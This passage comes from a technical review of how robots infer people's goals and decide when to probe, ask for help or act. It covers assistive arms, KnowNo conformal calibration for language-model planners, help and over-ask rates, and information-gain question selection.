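| Bayesian Delegation | 10 | 10 |

For the smoothie, the robot fetched yogurt and water while the cook added the distinctive ingredients, and it was certain of the dish by step 10. For the parfait, it wrongly fetched strawberries and blueberries because it mistook the dish for a version that also contains fruit. These tests, with two dishes and a cook who knew the method, show that the system can run on hardware but not how an ordinary cook would behave beside it.

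### Hide-and-seek

The same idea can apply when the other person does not want to be understood. In Ghose and colleagues' hide-and-seek game, a robot seeker chases a hider, which is a robot of the same type controlled by a person. The hider follows one of several routes to a hiding place and makes a fixed evasive move if it spots the seeker. Each robot sees only what is in front of its camera, so the seeker often has no history to work from. It does have a map, and if the map is small, the planner can calculate beforehand which squares are critical decision points, where the routes split.

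The seeker plans five steps ahead and prefers plans that bring the hider closer to one of these squares. In practice, the seeker showed itself, which triggered the hider's evasive move, and then moved out of sight. The hider returned to its route, and the seeker watched which way it turned at the junction. This works because the hider resumes its original plan when it believes nobody is watching.

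Ghose and colleagues tested the planner on four simulated maps with 20 games per experiment. On every map, it caught the hider sooner on average than a seeker that explored at random or one that headed straight for the hider. The direct chase often failed because the seeker kept entering the hider's view and triggering more evasive moves, which corrupted its estimate of the hider's route. In a real room, with a researcher steering the hider, the planner needed about 27 time steps over 30 games, compared with roughly 66 for random exploration and 51 for the direct chase. Neither alternative chose moves to gather information, so the results support probing but don't show whether critical decision points are the best way to choose a probe. The simulated hiders and the researcher also followed only routes on the seeker's list.

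### Assistive arms

People with severe motor impairments can use a robot arm to reach and grasp, but their controls are often limited. The robot's hand can move along three axes and rotate around three, but a joystick controls only two of these six motions at once, and a switch array in a headrest controls one. The user therefore has to keep switching between modes that control different motions. In shared control, a computer infers the target and adds its own commands to the user's, which saves the user effort if the inference is right.

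Gopinath and Argall's *Mode Switch Assistance To Maximize Human Intent Disambiguation* (2017) introduced inverse legibility, in which the robot acts to make a person's goal easier to infer from their commands. This reverses legible motion, in which the robot moves so that a person can infer its goal. Suppose a cup and a bottle are on shelves to the right of the robot's hand, with the cup above the hand's height and the bottle below it. In left–right mode, a user who wants either object will push right, so the command doesn't distinguish between them. In up–down mode, the user will push up for the cup and down for the bottle.

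The algorithm that Gopinath and Argall (2020), in *Active Intent Disambiguation for Shared Control Robots*, tested on a real arm chooses the mode and leaves the movement to the user. For each direction in which the hand could move, the program simulates a push both ways and predicts how the probabilities of the goals would change. It gives a direction a higher rating if

- the most likely goal becomes more probable,
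- its lead over the next goal grows,
- the probabilities of all the goals spread further apart, and
- they would continue to separate if the push went on.

The program adds up the ratings of the directions in each mode and switches to the mode with the highest total. Unlike information gain, this rule of thumb does not weight a push by how likely the user is to make it.

Eight people used the arm to reach for one of five objects and to pour out a cup and put it down. They did this with a joystick and with the head switches. Sometimes they switched modes themselves, and sometimes they pressed a button that had the computer choose the mode. With the head switches, the button significantly reduced the total number of presses. With the joystick, users made fewer mode switches, but presses of the new button cancelled out the reduction. Completion times did not differ significantly. Users succeeded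 in 148 of 160 trials with the button (92.5%) and in 94 of 96 without it (97.9%), and 13 of the 14 failures came in the pouring task. The difference in success rates could be chance, but there is no sign that the button made the tasks more reliable.

Participants preferred having the button overall, but only four of the eight found it user-friendly. The button took 2 to 2.5 seconds to respond. Some people asked for a mode and then immediately switched out of it without moving the arm, so the computer never received the command it had tried to elicit. Gopinath and Argall suspect that these users did not understand how their movements helped the robot. A study with people who have motor impairments was still to come.

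*Information Theoretic Intent Disambiguation via Contextual Nudges for Assistive Shared Control* (Gopinath, Thompson and Argall, 2022) describes a later version that does move the robot. The person and the computer take turns. If the computer is unsure of the goal on its turn, it moves the robot to a nearby position or switches mode so that the person's next command should reveal the most about it. In the shelf example, it could move the hand to the right, leaving the user to choose only between up and down. The kitchen robot does the same when it fetches the salt.

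The score for each candidate position is the information gain from the user's next command, minus a penalty for distance from the likely goals. The calculation includes a model of the user's errors, because a person who means to puff hard into a tube may puff softly. Gopinath and colleagues measured these errors for each participant beforehand. Once the computer's confidence in a goal is high enough, it uses its turn to move towards that goal instead.

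Nine people tried this, using a breath-operated sip-and-puff device to steer a simulated point robot to one of three or four goals. In half of the 432 trials, the computer only moved towards its current best guess. With disambiguation, users switched modes less, spent a smaller share of the time operating the device and finished sooner, and all three differences were statistically significant. Success rates were similar, at 93% against 90%. Because the same nine people produced all the trials, the evidence for these effects is weaker than 432 independent trials would provide.

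Reported workload hardly changed. Participants rated the disambiguating computer as quicker at inferring their goal, but they thought the other computer was better at helping them reach it. A move that helps the computer tell the possible goals apart may not look like progress to the person watching, even when it shortens the task.

The blending rule in both studies lets an early mistake about the person's goal have a large effect. With five objects on the table, the 2020 arm began to assist when the most probable goal reached a probability of 24%, and by 28% it supplied 70% of the command. With four goals, the 2022 robot supplied 80% of the command at a probability of 30%. Better evidence is therefore useful before the robot takes over, and some of the benefit of disambiguation may come from correcting a rule that gave the robot too much control too early.

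Users of assistive arms often keep steering after the computer has correctly inferred their goal, because they can't tell that it has. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) presents a system in which the arm moves in a way that makes its inferred goal obvious, so the user can either relax or correct it.

### Goals missing from the list

Ghose and colleagues' robot assigns probabilities to a list of 30 dishes, and these always add up to 1. If the cook is making a soup that isn't on the list, the robot may therefore become confident that the dish is stew. Critical decision points make this worse in one respect, because the robot arranges a moment when the cook must choose between the listed dishes, and a cook with another plan will still do something that fits one of them better than the rest.

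Some systems for robot arms don't need a list of goals fixed in advance. The one in *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025) uses a camera on the arm's hand to work out which objects the user might want to handle. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) treats shared control as a particle filter, a method that keeps a weighted sample of guesses and revises it as evidence arrives. Of 12 users, 11 preferred this system to two other assistance methods and to steering without help, and one preferred no help. Users complained that one of the other methods "often resisted their inputs" and that the second "kept interrupting by predicting the wrong goal". Both complaints describe what a partner experiences when a robot acts on a wrong guess, though neither concerns probing.

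A person can also change goals halfway through. Ghose and colleagues assume that people keep the same goal, act rationally and make no mistakes. They also assume strict turns in which nobody can wait, a predictable environment, and a task that splits into separate steps. They plan to relax the fixed-goal assumption and to have the robot learn or generate its policy banks. *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026) includes a user study scenario in which people switch from one piece of stationery to another as they reach. The robot can also cause the switch. In the example that opens *Visual Proactivity* (2026), a person is about to hand an object over at one place, sees the robot heading for another, and goes there instead. A robot that inferred the original goal from the final choice would be wrong here.

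Gopinath and Argall's 2020 system handles changes of goal by letting old evidence fade. Whenever the user stops sending commands, the probabilities of the possible goals drift back towards equal. In simulations with goals that changed at random, the system identified the current goal 87.5% of the time, about the same as a standard Bayesian update that allowed for changes of goal. A method based on the whole path so far identified it 59.2% of the time. The drift could be a drawback for slow users, who would have to show their intention again after stopping to rest.

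In some shared tasks, the robot's main uncertainty is what the person can do. In *Knowing When Not to Help*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) built an assistive robot that estimates from a few interactions how far a particular user can move each joint. If it overestimates the user's reach, it gives too little help, and if it underestimates it, it does things the person could have done alone.

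## How language-instructed robots decide when to ask for help

The kitchen robot that fetched the salt inferred the recipe from what the cook did next. A robot that takes instructions in words can ask instead, but it needs a rule for when to ask. Suppose someone tells it to put the bowl in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. Many such robots plan with a large language model, which turns the instruction and a description of the scene into a next step. The model may produce a confident-sounding step even though the instruction doesn't specify which bowl to use. If it chooses the metal one, the robot could start a fire.

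*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, a method that uses the model's unreliable confidence to decide whether the robot should act or ask for help, with an error rate that the user sets in advance. Much of the later work builds on this method.

### Five options and a cut-off

KnowNo has the language model write four different possible next steps, then adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". It shuffles the five, labels them A to E and asks the model which is correct. KnowNo uses the probability the model gives each letter as that option's score.

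A sentence's probability is the product of its words' probabilities, so a longer sentence tends to score lower however sensible it is. Scoring letters instead of sentences avoids this problem. In a simulation by Ren and colleagues with coloured blocks and bowls, when instructions used unusual names for the objects, the robot asked a person for help in 32% of situations with sentence scoring and 18% with letter scoring. When instructions used vague quantities such as "a few blocks", the rates were 100% and 79%.

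A score of 0.9 still doesn't mean that the option is right nine times out of ten. KnowNo corrects for this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's scores into a set of options containing the right one with a chosen probability. It needs N calibration cases, which are scenes and instructions like those the robot will meet, each with the correct option marked by a person. Each case i gets a nonconformity score:

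s_i = 1 − (the model's score for the correct option)

A high value means that the model did badly on that case. If the user accepts an error rate of ε, the threshold q is the k-th smallest of these values, where

k = (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up

For a new instruction, the robot forms a prediction set of every option that scores at least 1 − q. If the set holds one option, the robot carries it out. If it holds more, the robot shows them to the person and asks which is right.

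With 19 calibration cases and an error rate of 20%, k is 20 × 0.8 = 16. If the 16th smallest nonconformity score is 0.7, the cut-off is 0.3. In the microwave example, simplified to four options, suppose the model scores the plastic bowl 0.45, the metal bowl 0.35, moving the plastic bowl to the stove 0.12 and an unlisted option 0.08. Both bowls score above the cut-off and stay in the set, so the robot asks which one to use. If the plastic bowl had scored 0.75 and no other option more than 0.15, the robot would have gone ahead without asking.

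A robot with a worse model asks for help more often. If the model had often given the correct option a low score during calibration, the 16th smallest value might be 0.9 and the cut-off 0.1, so three options would stay in the set. When Ren and colleagues replaced their usual model, Google's PaLM 2, with GPT-3.5, which strongly favoured options D and E whatever they contained, the help rate rose from 67% to 86%. The correct option was still in the set 87% of the time, against a target of 85%.

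If the model gives all four options an equal score of 0.25, none reaches the 0.3 cut-off and the set is empty. KnowNo still asks the person for help, because the set doesn't hold exactly one option, but it has no options to offer them and the operation stops.

### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee comes from ranking the nonconformity scores of the new case and the 19 calibration cases from lowest to highest. If the new case comes from the same source as the calibration cases, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places. The correct option stays in the set if the new score is among the lowest 16, which then has a probability of 16/20, or 80%, however bad the language model is.

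On average, over cases like those in the calibration set, the prediction set contains the correct option at least 1 − ε of the time. To extend this result to task completion, Ren and colleagues assume that the person always answers correctly, that the text given to the model describes the relevant objects, and that the robot can carry out the selected step.

This average is taken over random draws of the calibration cases, so an unlucky draw can give lower coverage (the share of new cases whose set of options contains the correct one). With only 19 calibration cases, about one draw in a hundred would leave the true coverage below 56%. Ren and colleagues therefore used 400 cases and calibrated for a stricter error rate. To be 99% sure of at least 85% coverage with 400 cases, a designer has to calibrate for an error rate of about 11% instead of 15%.

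Coverage is also an average over kinds of instruction. Suppose 80% of the calibration instructions are clear, and the set contains the correct option for 95% of these but for only half of the ambiguous 20%. Overall coverage is 86%, which meets a target of 85%. In a home where half of all instructions are ambiguous, the same cut-off gives 72.5%. A robot calibrated in one household can therefore miss its target in another, even if the kinds of instruction are the same.

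Liang, Zhang and Fisac (2024), in *Introspective Planning*, tested KnowNo on 100 instructions with new objects and scenes. They counted a success whenever KnowNo's set of candidate actions included what the user wanted. The success rate was 80% with GPT-3.5 and 85% with GPT-4, compared with 83% for both models on familiar instructions. With so few cases, these differences could be chance. The new instructions were also of the same general sort as the familiar ones, so the results are weak evidence about larger shifts.

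KnowNo's 85% success guarantee covers all instructions, including those where the robot asks for help, so users could easily overestimate how often the robot is right when it doesn't ask. When Liang and colleagues tested KnowNo on household instructions that included safety hazards, its overall success rate was 84.5%, very close to the target. But it asked for help on about 77.5% of the instructions, and when it went ahead without asking, it was wrong 35.3% of the time. Those mistakes were only about 8% of all cases, which is within the permitted 15%.

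In one of Ren and colleagues' cases, a person asked a robot to put the soda in the drawer when there were two sodas and two drawers. KnowNo kept only one option, the Coke in the top drawer, which happened to be what the person wanted. Ren and colleagues attribute this result to the model's bias towards top drawers. If the person had meant the other drawer, the robot would have used the wrong one without asking.

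### Tasks with several steps

Most household jobs take several steps, and these steps are not independent, since what the robot sees at one step depends on what it did at the step before. Calibrating each step separately also lets errors build up. With 80% coverage at each of three steps, all three sets contain the correct option only 51% of the time if the errors are independent, and the figure could be as low as 40% if they are not.

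KnowNo treats the whole task as one case and gives it the lowest score that the model assigned to the correct option at any step. If the correct options scored 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, the task scores 0.4 and its nonconformity score is 0.6. The threshold is then calculated from the calibration tasks with the same formula as before.

The lowest score clears the cut-off exactly when the score at every step does, so the robot can apply the same cut-off one step at a time without seeing the later steps. With probability at least 1 − ε, the set contains the correct option at every step. Calibration assumes that the earlier steps of each task went right. This also holds at run time until a set first leaves out the correct option, and by then the task counts as a failure.

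This makes the robot more cautious, because the hardest step of each calibration task determines the cut-off for the easy ones. Labelling also takes longer. It took about four hours to label 400 cases for tasks with several steps, compared with an hour and a half for single steps.

When several options are acceptable, as when either a Coke or a Sprite would do, the guarantee covers only the one that the model scored highest. In a task with several steps, the person is therefore supposed to pick the highest-ranked option they would accept. If they pick a lower one because they prefer it, the proof no longer covers the rest of the task.

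### How often the first robots asked

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on three physical set-ups. In the first, a robot arm sorted toy food onto two plates according to a person's tastes after learning only some of them, with a success target of 75% over 50 trials. In the second, a mobile robot in an office kitchen fetched things, put them away or threw them out, with a target of 85%. In the third, a pair of robot arms at a table received only ambiguous instructions, also with a target of 85%. The pair succeeded in 9 of 10 trials and asked for help in 9 of the 10. In the sorting and kitchen tests, the researchers compared KnowNo with Simple Set, a method that treats the model's scores as true probabilities and adds options, starting with the highest-scoring, until their total passes a chosen level. They tuned Simple Set to match KnowNo's planning success so that they could compare how much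 help each method needed.

| Robot and method | Correct plan (%) | Task completed (%) | Help rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, KnowNo | 76 | 74 | 58 of steps, 92 of trials |
| Sorting, Simple Set | 76 | 72 | 72 of steps, 100 of trials |
| Sorting, never asks | 41 | 38 | 0 |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 87 | 76 | 67 |
| Kitchen, Simple Set | 87 | 75 | 81 |
| Kitchen, never asks | 62 | 51 | 0 |

KnowNo met its target for correct plans in both of these tests, with 14 percentage points less help than Simple Set. In the kitchen, however, the robot completed only 76% of its tasks, because the 85% target covers choosing a correct plan but not carrying it out. The robot's plans were correct 87% of the time, and it physically managed the chosen action about 86% of the time, which together give an expected completion rate of about 75%.

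The kitchen robot asked for help two times in three, and the sorting robot asked at least once in 92% of its trials. These rates are high partly because the researchers wrote many of the instructions to be ambiguous, and partly because KnowNo keeps down the average number of options in the set, not the number of questions. Two sets of three options have the same average size as a set of one and a set of five, but they lead to two questions instead of one. Ren and colleagues listed minimising the number of questions as future work. They simulated a person with fixed tastes in the sorting test and assumed accurate answers throughout, so none of these figures includes human error.

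### Fewer needless questions

A robot should ask for help when an instruction is ambiguous, so a low help rate isn't a good sign by itself. Liang and colleagues therefore measured the over-ask rate, the share of clear instructions for which the robot still asks for help. It was 51.3% for KnowNo with GPT-4.

Their solution is to have the model reason about the ambiguity before it scores the options. They first give the model example instructions with the options a person marked as valid, and the model explains in writing why those options are valid. When a new instruction arrives, the system finds the three most similar examples and adds their explanations to the prompt. The model then writes its own reasoning and scores the options, and conformal prediction sets the cut-off as in KnowNo. They also tested a version without conformal prediction, in which the model states directly which options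 are valid.

| Method (GPT-4, 200 instructions) | Success (%) | Help rate (%) | Over-ask rate (%) | Wrong when it didn't ask (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 84.5 | 77.5 | 51.3 | 35.3 |
| Introspective planning with conformal prediction | 87.5 | 63.0 | 6.4 | 21.6 |
| Introspective planning, direct answer | 96.5 | 67.5 | 0.0 | 3.8 |

Better reasoning removed most of the needless questions. The version without a guarantee also did better than the one with a guarantee on every measure in the table except the help rate. Liang and colleagues call this a trade-off between a guarantee and a less conservative planner. One likely cause is that their conformal method assumes exactly one option is correct, which doesn't suit an instruction with several valid readings. They tried a version that allowed several correct options, but its prediction sets were too large to be useful. The language models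 in these tests date from 2023 or earlier, and newer ones would probably ask fewer needless questions. The conformal guarantee would still hold if someone calibrated each new model.

Lidard, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction*, reduce the number of questions a robot asks by having it ask only when the answer could change its action. Their example robot sorts objects into bins after seeing a few that a person has already sorted. It predicts what the person might have had in mind for each bin, keeps every intent that scores above a cut-off and plans an action for each. A carrot could belong with the vegetables or with the orange things, so the robot asks. But if the two intents left are "vegetables" and "produce", both lead to the same bin, and the robot sorts the carrot without asking. Similarly, the merging car had no reason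 to nudge a driver whose reaction would not change its plan.

Their method can also limit several risks at once, such as the probability of failing and the probability of asking. The designer tries many combinations of the cut-off and the predictor's settings on calibration cases, and keeps only those that pass a statistical test for every limit. Lidard and colleagues report that their method needed 5% to 30% less help than the methods they compared it with. Like Ren and colleagues, they assume that the person cooperates and reveals their true intent when asked.

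### When the robot may lack the skill

KnowNo's options are sentences, and KnowNo assumes that the robot can do whatever the chosen sentence describes. That assumption is harder to defend for newer controllers that turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements, without writing a plan first. Researchers call such a controller a vision-language-action model when it is a single network trained on images, text and robot actions. This kind of model has no list of sentences to score, and the right response to uncertainty may be to ask for a demonstration.

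Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, built the list of options from the robot's own movements. Their system samples ten possible movement sequences from the controller. A learned simulator predicts the result of each, and a vision-language model describes the results in words, such as "the robot inserts the block into the back right hole". The system merges descriptions that mean the same and adds "none of the above". The options are therefore open-ended text, but each one corresponds to something that the robot would actually try. Conformal prediction then produces a set with three possible outcomes:

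- If the set holds one movement, the robot carries it out.
- If it holds more than one option, the robot asks a question in words.
- If it holds only "none of the above", the robot asks a person to take over the controls, and it later learns from the correction.

The calibration is stricter than KnowNo's because it uses the lowest-scoring valid option from any step of each case, so that the set should include every valid option instead of at least one. Yuan and colleagues also changed how the model produces its scores. Suppose a user says "put the block in my dominant-hand side hole" and all ten sampled movements go to the right-hand hole. A model that scores the descriptions directly will favour the right-hand hole because no other hole is described. Yuan and colleagues have the model first list what the user might mean, with a probability for each meaning, and then score the descriptions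 separately under each one. The possibility that the user is left-handed then shifts some of the score to "none of the above".

They calibrated on 80 cases, half of them ambiguous, for 85% coverage, and tested on 40. Their scoring method reached that coverage with fewer needless questions than the alternatives. In ambiguous cases, a real robot arm that could ask questions succeeded 15 percentage points more often than one that used the same kind of model without calibration. With 20 ambiguous trials per task, the difference is three trials and could easily be chance.

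The reductions in human effort are larger. The figures below are the share of a task's steps in which a person had to intervene, counting each question as one step.

| Who or what decides when a person steps in | Placing a cup (%) | Inserting a block (%) | Simulated nut on a peg (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan's calibrated sets | 6 | 5 | 5.8 |
| A person watching the robot | 10 | 6 | 20 |
| Disagreement among several copies of the controller | 16 | 26 | 27 |

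Disagreement between copies is a poor trigger for asking for help because there may be several good ways to pick up a cup, so the copies can differ without any of them being wrong. The comparison depends partly on counting a question as a single step, but a question that interrupts someone in another room could be a bigger burden than that.

*INSIGHT* (2025) describes a method for predicting when a robot should ask for help. It measures the robot model's uncertainty about each small piece of a movement as the model generates it, and a second network makes the prediction from how this uncertainty changes over time. The method worked most reliably when trained on detailed labels, though coarser labels were a practical substitute. The researchers considered conformal prediction a useful diagnostic baseline, but concluded that controllers whose actions unfold over time need methods designed for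 them.

### Calibrating on whole tasks

Conformal prediction is hard to apply to a controller that acts many times a second, because no single movement is clearly right or wrong. Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, calibrate on the outcome of the task instead. Their system, R2-VLA, adds a small network to a vision-language-action model that looks up similar expert demonstrations as it works. The network predicts how far the model's next movement will be from an expert's. If the predicted error is below a threshold, the robot acts. Otherwise, it hands that decision to the expert.

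The designer can't work out the best threshold from recorded data, because asking for help at one point changes everything that happens afterwards. Liu and colleagues therefore run a set of calibration tasks from start to finish with each candidate threshold and count the failures F. They then calculate

p = the probability of F or fewer failures if the true failure rate were exactly ε

A small p is evidence that the true rate is below ε. With several candidates, a bad one might pass by luck, so each must meet a stricter standard, p ≤ δ/K, where K is the number of candidates and δ is the accepted probability of certifying any bad one. The designer then picks the passing candidate that asked for help least often.

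Suppose the user accepts a failure rate of 20% and the designer tests 10 thresholds on 100 tasks each with δ = 10%. Each threshold needs p ≤ 1%, so it can fail at most 10 tasks (p is about 0.6%), since 11 failures give a p of about 1.3%. The robot's observed failure rate must therefore be about half the rate being certified, and it would have to be even lower with fewer calibration tasks.

They tested R2-VLA with three models on a simulated robot arm. Each row below averages four groups of tasks.

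| Model | Success without help (%) | Success with R2-VLA (%) | Decisions handed to the expert (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniVLA | 51.8 | 62.8 | 20.8 |
| OpenVLA | 57.4 | 68.6 | 33.3 |
| π0-FAST | 62.8 | 72.0 | 49.0 |

R2-VLA met its target in 11 of 12 combinations of model and task group and missed it by about one point in the other. It also asked for help at useful moments. When the π0-FAST robot handed over the same number of decisions at random, its average success rate rose by only 2.7 points, compared with 9.2 for R2-VLA.

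The targets were modest, though, typically at least 5 points above the model's success rate alone. On the longest tasks, π0-FAST handed two-thirds of its decisions to the expert and still succeeded only 42.7% of the time, against a target of 40%. The expert was another trained controller, so no person had to answer, and Liu and colleagues' bound on the failure rate starts from the expert's own failures. A help rate of 49% here is also much more demanding than KnowNo's 67%, because a person would have to supply half of all the movements and could hardly do anything else in the meantime.

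R2-VLA adds every expert correction to its store of demonstrations, so the robot's behaviour changes and the guarantee for the old threshold no longer holds. Liu and colleagues therefore repeat the whole calibration procedure on fresh tasks after each batch of corrections. They divide δ among the planned rounds of calibration so that the guarantee covers all of them together. In simulation, the robot succeeded more often and asked for help less often over successive rounds. Yuan and colleagues likewise recalibrate after their robot has learned from corrections. Other methods adjust the robot's caution during a task, but Lidard and colleagues point out that these assume a conservative fallback is always available.

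Recalibration also has to use tasks drawn from the conditions the robot now faces. In the example with 10 thresholds and 100 tasks, each round takes 1,000 complete runs. A simulator can do this easily, but at five minutes a run, a physical robot would need about 83 hours, with an expert on hand the whole time to answer its requests for help.

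## Choosing between a question and a probing movement

Calibration can determine when a robot should stop and get help, but not how it should get the missing information. It can ask the person, make a movement that draws out a reaction, look at the scene again, or wait for the person to do something. The same calculation applies to every option, weighing the information gained against the drawbacks of getting it. The merging car gains 0.278 bits from its nudge, the same as it would from a yes/no question that drivers answered wrongly one time in five.

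### What a question is worth

A robot can score a question q by its information gain minus a price:

score(q) = IG(q) − c(q)

Here IG(q) is the average information gain over the possible answers, and c(q) is the person's effort in bits. The chance of a wrong answer doesn't need a separate term because it already lowers IG(q).

Suppose someone asks for a cup and there are four on the shelf, all equally likely to be the one they want. One is red and the others are white. Two are porcelain and two are stoneware. "Is it porcelain?" splits the cups evenly and gains 1 bit if the person answers correctly. "Is it the red one?" gains only 0.81 bits, because the answer is no three times in four, which leaves three cups. But people can tell red from white more easily than porcelain from stoneware.

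| How people answer "Is it porcelain?" | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|
| Always correctly | 1.00 |
| "I don't know" 15% of the time, otherwise correctly | 0.85 |
| Wrongly 5% of the time | 0.71 |
| Wrongly 15% of the time | 0.39 |

The colour question becomes the better choice if people answer the harder question wrong about 3% of the time, or if having to turn the cup over to check carries an effort penalty of 0.2 bits. A wrong answer does much more damage than "I don't know", so the robot should make that easy to say. Even with perfect answers, asking about the cups one at a time takes only 2.25 questions on average, compared with 2 for even splits.

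In *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions*, Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026) built a robot that calculates the information gain for six attributes, such as colour, shape and material. To find out which attributes are easy to recall, they had 1,200 people look at an object, close the picture and rank its features. The robot uses this ranking only to break ties, so it would still ask about porcelain in the example. It identified the right object 88.5% of the time in a test built on 120 scenes. The test covered only the first question of each exchange.

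*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) includes a penalty for interrupting, which is highest just after the robot has asked something and then falls steadily to a minimum. To simplify the calculation, the method assumes that all answers to a question are equally likely. Taken literally, this assumption would assign 1.21 bits to "Is it the red one?", more than any yes/no answer can carry. It would also rank that question above one that splits the options evenly, even for people who answer both perfectly.

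### Easy questions about preferences

Robots also ask people about their preferences. In *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019), robots showed a person two movements and asked which they preferred. Each answer updated the robot's belief about the person's reward function. An established method, volume removal, chooses the question expected to rule out the most candidate reward functions. If a robot is learning how fast to reach for a plate, this method might have it offer a choice between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second, which hardly anyone could tell apart.

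Volume removal scores a question by the average of 1 − P(answer | reward function). If the two movements are identical, every person picks each with probability 0.5, so the score is 0.5. If half the candidate people would certainly choose one movement and half the other, the score is also 0.5. Bıyık and colleagues proved that no two-option question can score higher, so the identical pair ties for best despite being useless. Information gain is 1 bit for the question that splits people in half, but 0 bits for the identical pair, because it draws the same mix of reactions from everyone, as the violent cut-in does.

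Fifteen people tried both methods in driving and object-tossing simulations, and 12 people tried them with a Fetch robot. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced them. People found the information-gain questions significantly easier in all three settings. In the simulations, they also preferred the behaviour that the robot had learned from those questions. The information-gain method relies on the noisily rational model to predict which questions are easy, so it could misjudge someone who struggles with comparisons that the model predicts are easy.

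Bıyık and colleagues also derived a rule that stops the robot when the burden of asking its best remaining question exceeds the information it expects to gain. They proved this rule optimal because, on average, earlier answers can only reduce what a later question adds. The proof holds when that gain is measured in bits, but not when it is measured as value of information. At a penalty of 20, the merging car's first nudge was worth nothing alone, while the pair of nudges was worth 0.88 seconds. The proof also assumes that the burden of asking each question is fixed. If interrupting becomes less of a burden over time, a robot whose best question isn't worth asking now may do better to wait and ask later.

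### Requests that a bystander can follow

The wording of a request also affects how often people get it wrong. In *Asking for Help Using Inverse Semantics* (Tellex, Knepper and colleagues, 2014), a team of robots assembled IKEA tables and asked a person for help when something failed. They used a model of how people match words to objects to search for a sentence that would lead a listener to take the action the robots needed.

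Suppose there are two white table legs, and the robot needs the one on the black table. The phrase "the white leg" might match each of them with a score of 0.9. Adding "on the black table" might lower the score to 0.72 for the right leg and 0.09 for the other. (These scores are invented.) A robot that looked only for the best match would choose the shorter phrase. Inverse semantics instead estimates the probability that the listener will pick the right leg:

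"the white leg": 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.9) = 50%

"the white leg on the black table": 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.09) = 89%

In an online test, people read a request and chose which of five videos showed the action it described.

| Source of the request | Correct choices (%) |
|---|---|
| "Help me" | 21.0 |
| Fixed template, such as "Please hand me part 2" | 47.0 |
| Best match to the object | 52.3 |
| Inverse semantics | 64.3 |
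| Written by a person | 94.0 |

Random guessing would be correct 20% of the time. Inverse semantics did significantly better than the template but far worse than people. Most of its failures came from ambiguous wording, such as describing a leg as "near" a table, which could also mean the leg was under it.

In the user study in *Asking for Help Using Inverse Semantics*, 16 people worked on their own assembly task beside the robots. Eight heard "Please help me" and eight heard the specific requests. The specific requests led to more interventions without an error (77.6%, up from 57.1%) and more that succeeded within a minute (80%, up from 70.3%), though the second difference could be chance. Across both groups, people failed to meet 26 of 102 requests in time. The researchers also had to step in 34 times to protect the hardware or break a software loop, so an untrained person could not have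 kept the robots running alone.

### One price list for asking, waiting and acting

*Reducing Errors in Object-Fetching Interactions through Social Feedback*, by Whitney, Rosen and colleagues, treats asking, waiting and choosing an object as actions in one POMDP. A person requests one of six objects by speaking and pointing. The robot can pick an object, point at one and say "this one?", or wait for more evidence. Its reward is 10 for picking the right object and −12.5 for picking a wrong one. Asking a question carries a penalty of 6, and each step of waiting carries a penalty of 1. The researchers first set the penalties for asking and waiting to the number of seconds each action takes, then tuned them.

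Suppose only two objects are plausible and the robot gives the likelier one a probability of p. Picking it immediately scores

10p − 12.5(1 − p)

If people answer correctly 99% of the time, as Whitney and colleagues assumed, asking first scores 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 12.5 − 6, or about 3.8, so the robot should ask if p is below 0.72. If the penalty for a wrong object were only 2, the robot should guess even at 50%. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) models the same choice in people, on the expectation that uncertainty matters most when mistakes have serious consequences.

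Whitney and colleagues tested this with 16 people, who each made 54 requests. The objects came in identical pairs, so words alone could not identify the one a person wanted. For half of the participants, the objects were close together and too far away to point at precisely. In this condition, the POMDP robot was 11.1 percentage points more accurate than one that never asked. It was also 1.05 seconds faster than one that always asked at least once and kept asking until it was 95% sure. When the objects were easy to point at, all three robots were over 97% accurate, but always asking wasted 3.28 seconds per request.

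Asking more questions led to more errors, because the speech recogniser sometimes heard "yes" as "hand". But when the robot that never asked was unsure and waited, people sometimes did not realise that it needed more information, so they stopped and the interaction stalled.

The burden of a question also depends on how the robot asks it. In *Mixed Reality as a Bidirectional Communication Interface for Human-Robot Interaction*, Rosen, Whitney and colleagues ran a similar test with 80 people in three groups, all wearing a headset.

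| How the robot asked | Correct object (%) | Average time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| It never asked | 72 | 7.6 |
| It pointed or looked at an object | 82 | 8.1 |
| It highlighted an object in the headset | 93 | 5.1 |

Highlighting was faster and more accurate than moving. The researchers reported a speed-up of 160%, but the average times give about 60%. A robot can look at an object more quickly than it can point to it, but people can tell only roughly where the robot is looking, so the planner used looking when the objects were far apart.

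A robot can also combine kinds of question. The robot in *Interactive Robotic Grasping with Attribute-Guided Disambiguation* (2022) first asks about attributes such as colour to eliminate objects, then asks by pointing. It reached 92.69% accuracy with an average of 1.71 questions, the best result among three POMDP planners, one of which could ask only by pointing.

### Looking again before asking

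Some of the information a robot lacks is about its surroundings rather than the person's intent. In *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation*, Liu and Yang (2026) let a robot arm with a camera choose between moving the camera, asking the user and selecting an object. They compared this robot with one that guessed from its first view and two that could ask but couldn't move the camera before choosing.

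In three of the nine scenes, the robot that could move its camera read a hidden or tiny detail from a new angle, while the two fixed-camera robots had to ask about it. In two others, the object was outside the first view, and only the moving-camera robot found it, since the fixed robots could ask only about what they saw. In two scenes with medicines, looking could not show which one the user wanted, but the moving-camera robot read the labels first and could then ask by name. Each method had one trial per scene, so the 36 trials illustrate the distinction between moving and asking but don't give reliable success rates.

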